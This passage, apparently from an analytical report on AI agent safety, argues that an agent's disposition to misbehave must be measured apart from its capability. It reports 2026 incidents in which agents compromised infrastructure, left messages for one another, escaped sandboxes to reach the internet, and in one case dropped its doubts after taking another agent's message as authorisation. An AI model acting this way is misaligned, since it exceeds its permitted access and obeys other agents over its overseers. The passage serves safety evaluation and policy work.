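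A developer can change $d$ greatly without training a new model. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's production software and system prompt could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure in the cybersecurity test more than 100-fold. A time horizon that doubles every 4 months takes more than two years to change by that factor. Behavior also varied between agents in the July attack. Some refused to take part, while one put aside its doubts after it took another agent's message for authorisation.

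A developer therefore has to measure an agent's disposition separately from its capability, in the setting where the agent will work. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model obeys restrictions, and puts them in its alignment chapter, apart from the capability assessments. It also includes a forecast of misbehavior based on simulated internal coding work. Such a forecast is more relevant to unattended operation than a time horizon is, provided the simulated work resembles the real work.

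### When to start looking

The capability trend may still help in deciding when to look for such behavior, because it gives a rough idea of when an inclination toward it will become dangerous. A high $d$ does little harm while $s$ is close to zero, and may go unnoticed. The earlier models that gave up at the edge of the sandbox might have gone further if they had been able to. OpenAI argues that persistent models have more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and that missed failures may have greater consequences as tasks get longer. It also acknowledges that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

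The events of 2026 partly support this argument. In May, AISI reported that two models were far above its earlier cyber trends. With a rule to recheck its sandboxes after such a jump, OpenAI would have started looking around the time its agents first left messages for one another (12 May) and first reached the internet (26 May). The Hugging Face breach began more than six weeks later. But an OpenAI team noticed the behavior in late May, so an earlier inspection would have helped only if the company had also had clear rules about whom to tell and what to stop.

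Developers can also use the trend to decide when to repeat a containment test. OpenAI decided to resume in October based on what its strongest agents had been able to find, and stronger agents may find more. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will have doubled again by mid-January 2027. OpenAI says it now tests its containment continuously, which is safer than waiting for that date.

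OpenAI has since proposed an industry-wide rule that uses both kinds of evidence. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each in a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI would judge when a model reaches a threshold partly by how well it predicts text, and wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor the model. It has not yet settled the first threshold or what developers must do to pass it. OpenAI found serious problems in GPT-6.1 only weeks after releasing GPT-6, which is a reason to test behavior between thresholds too.
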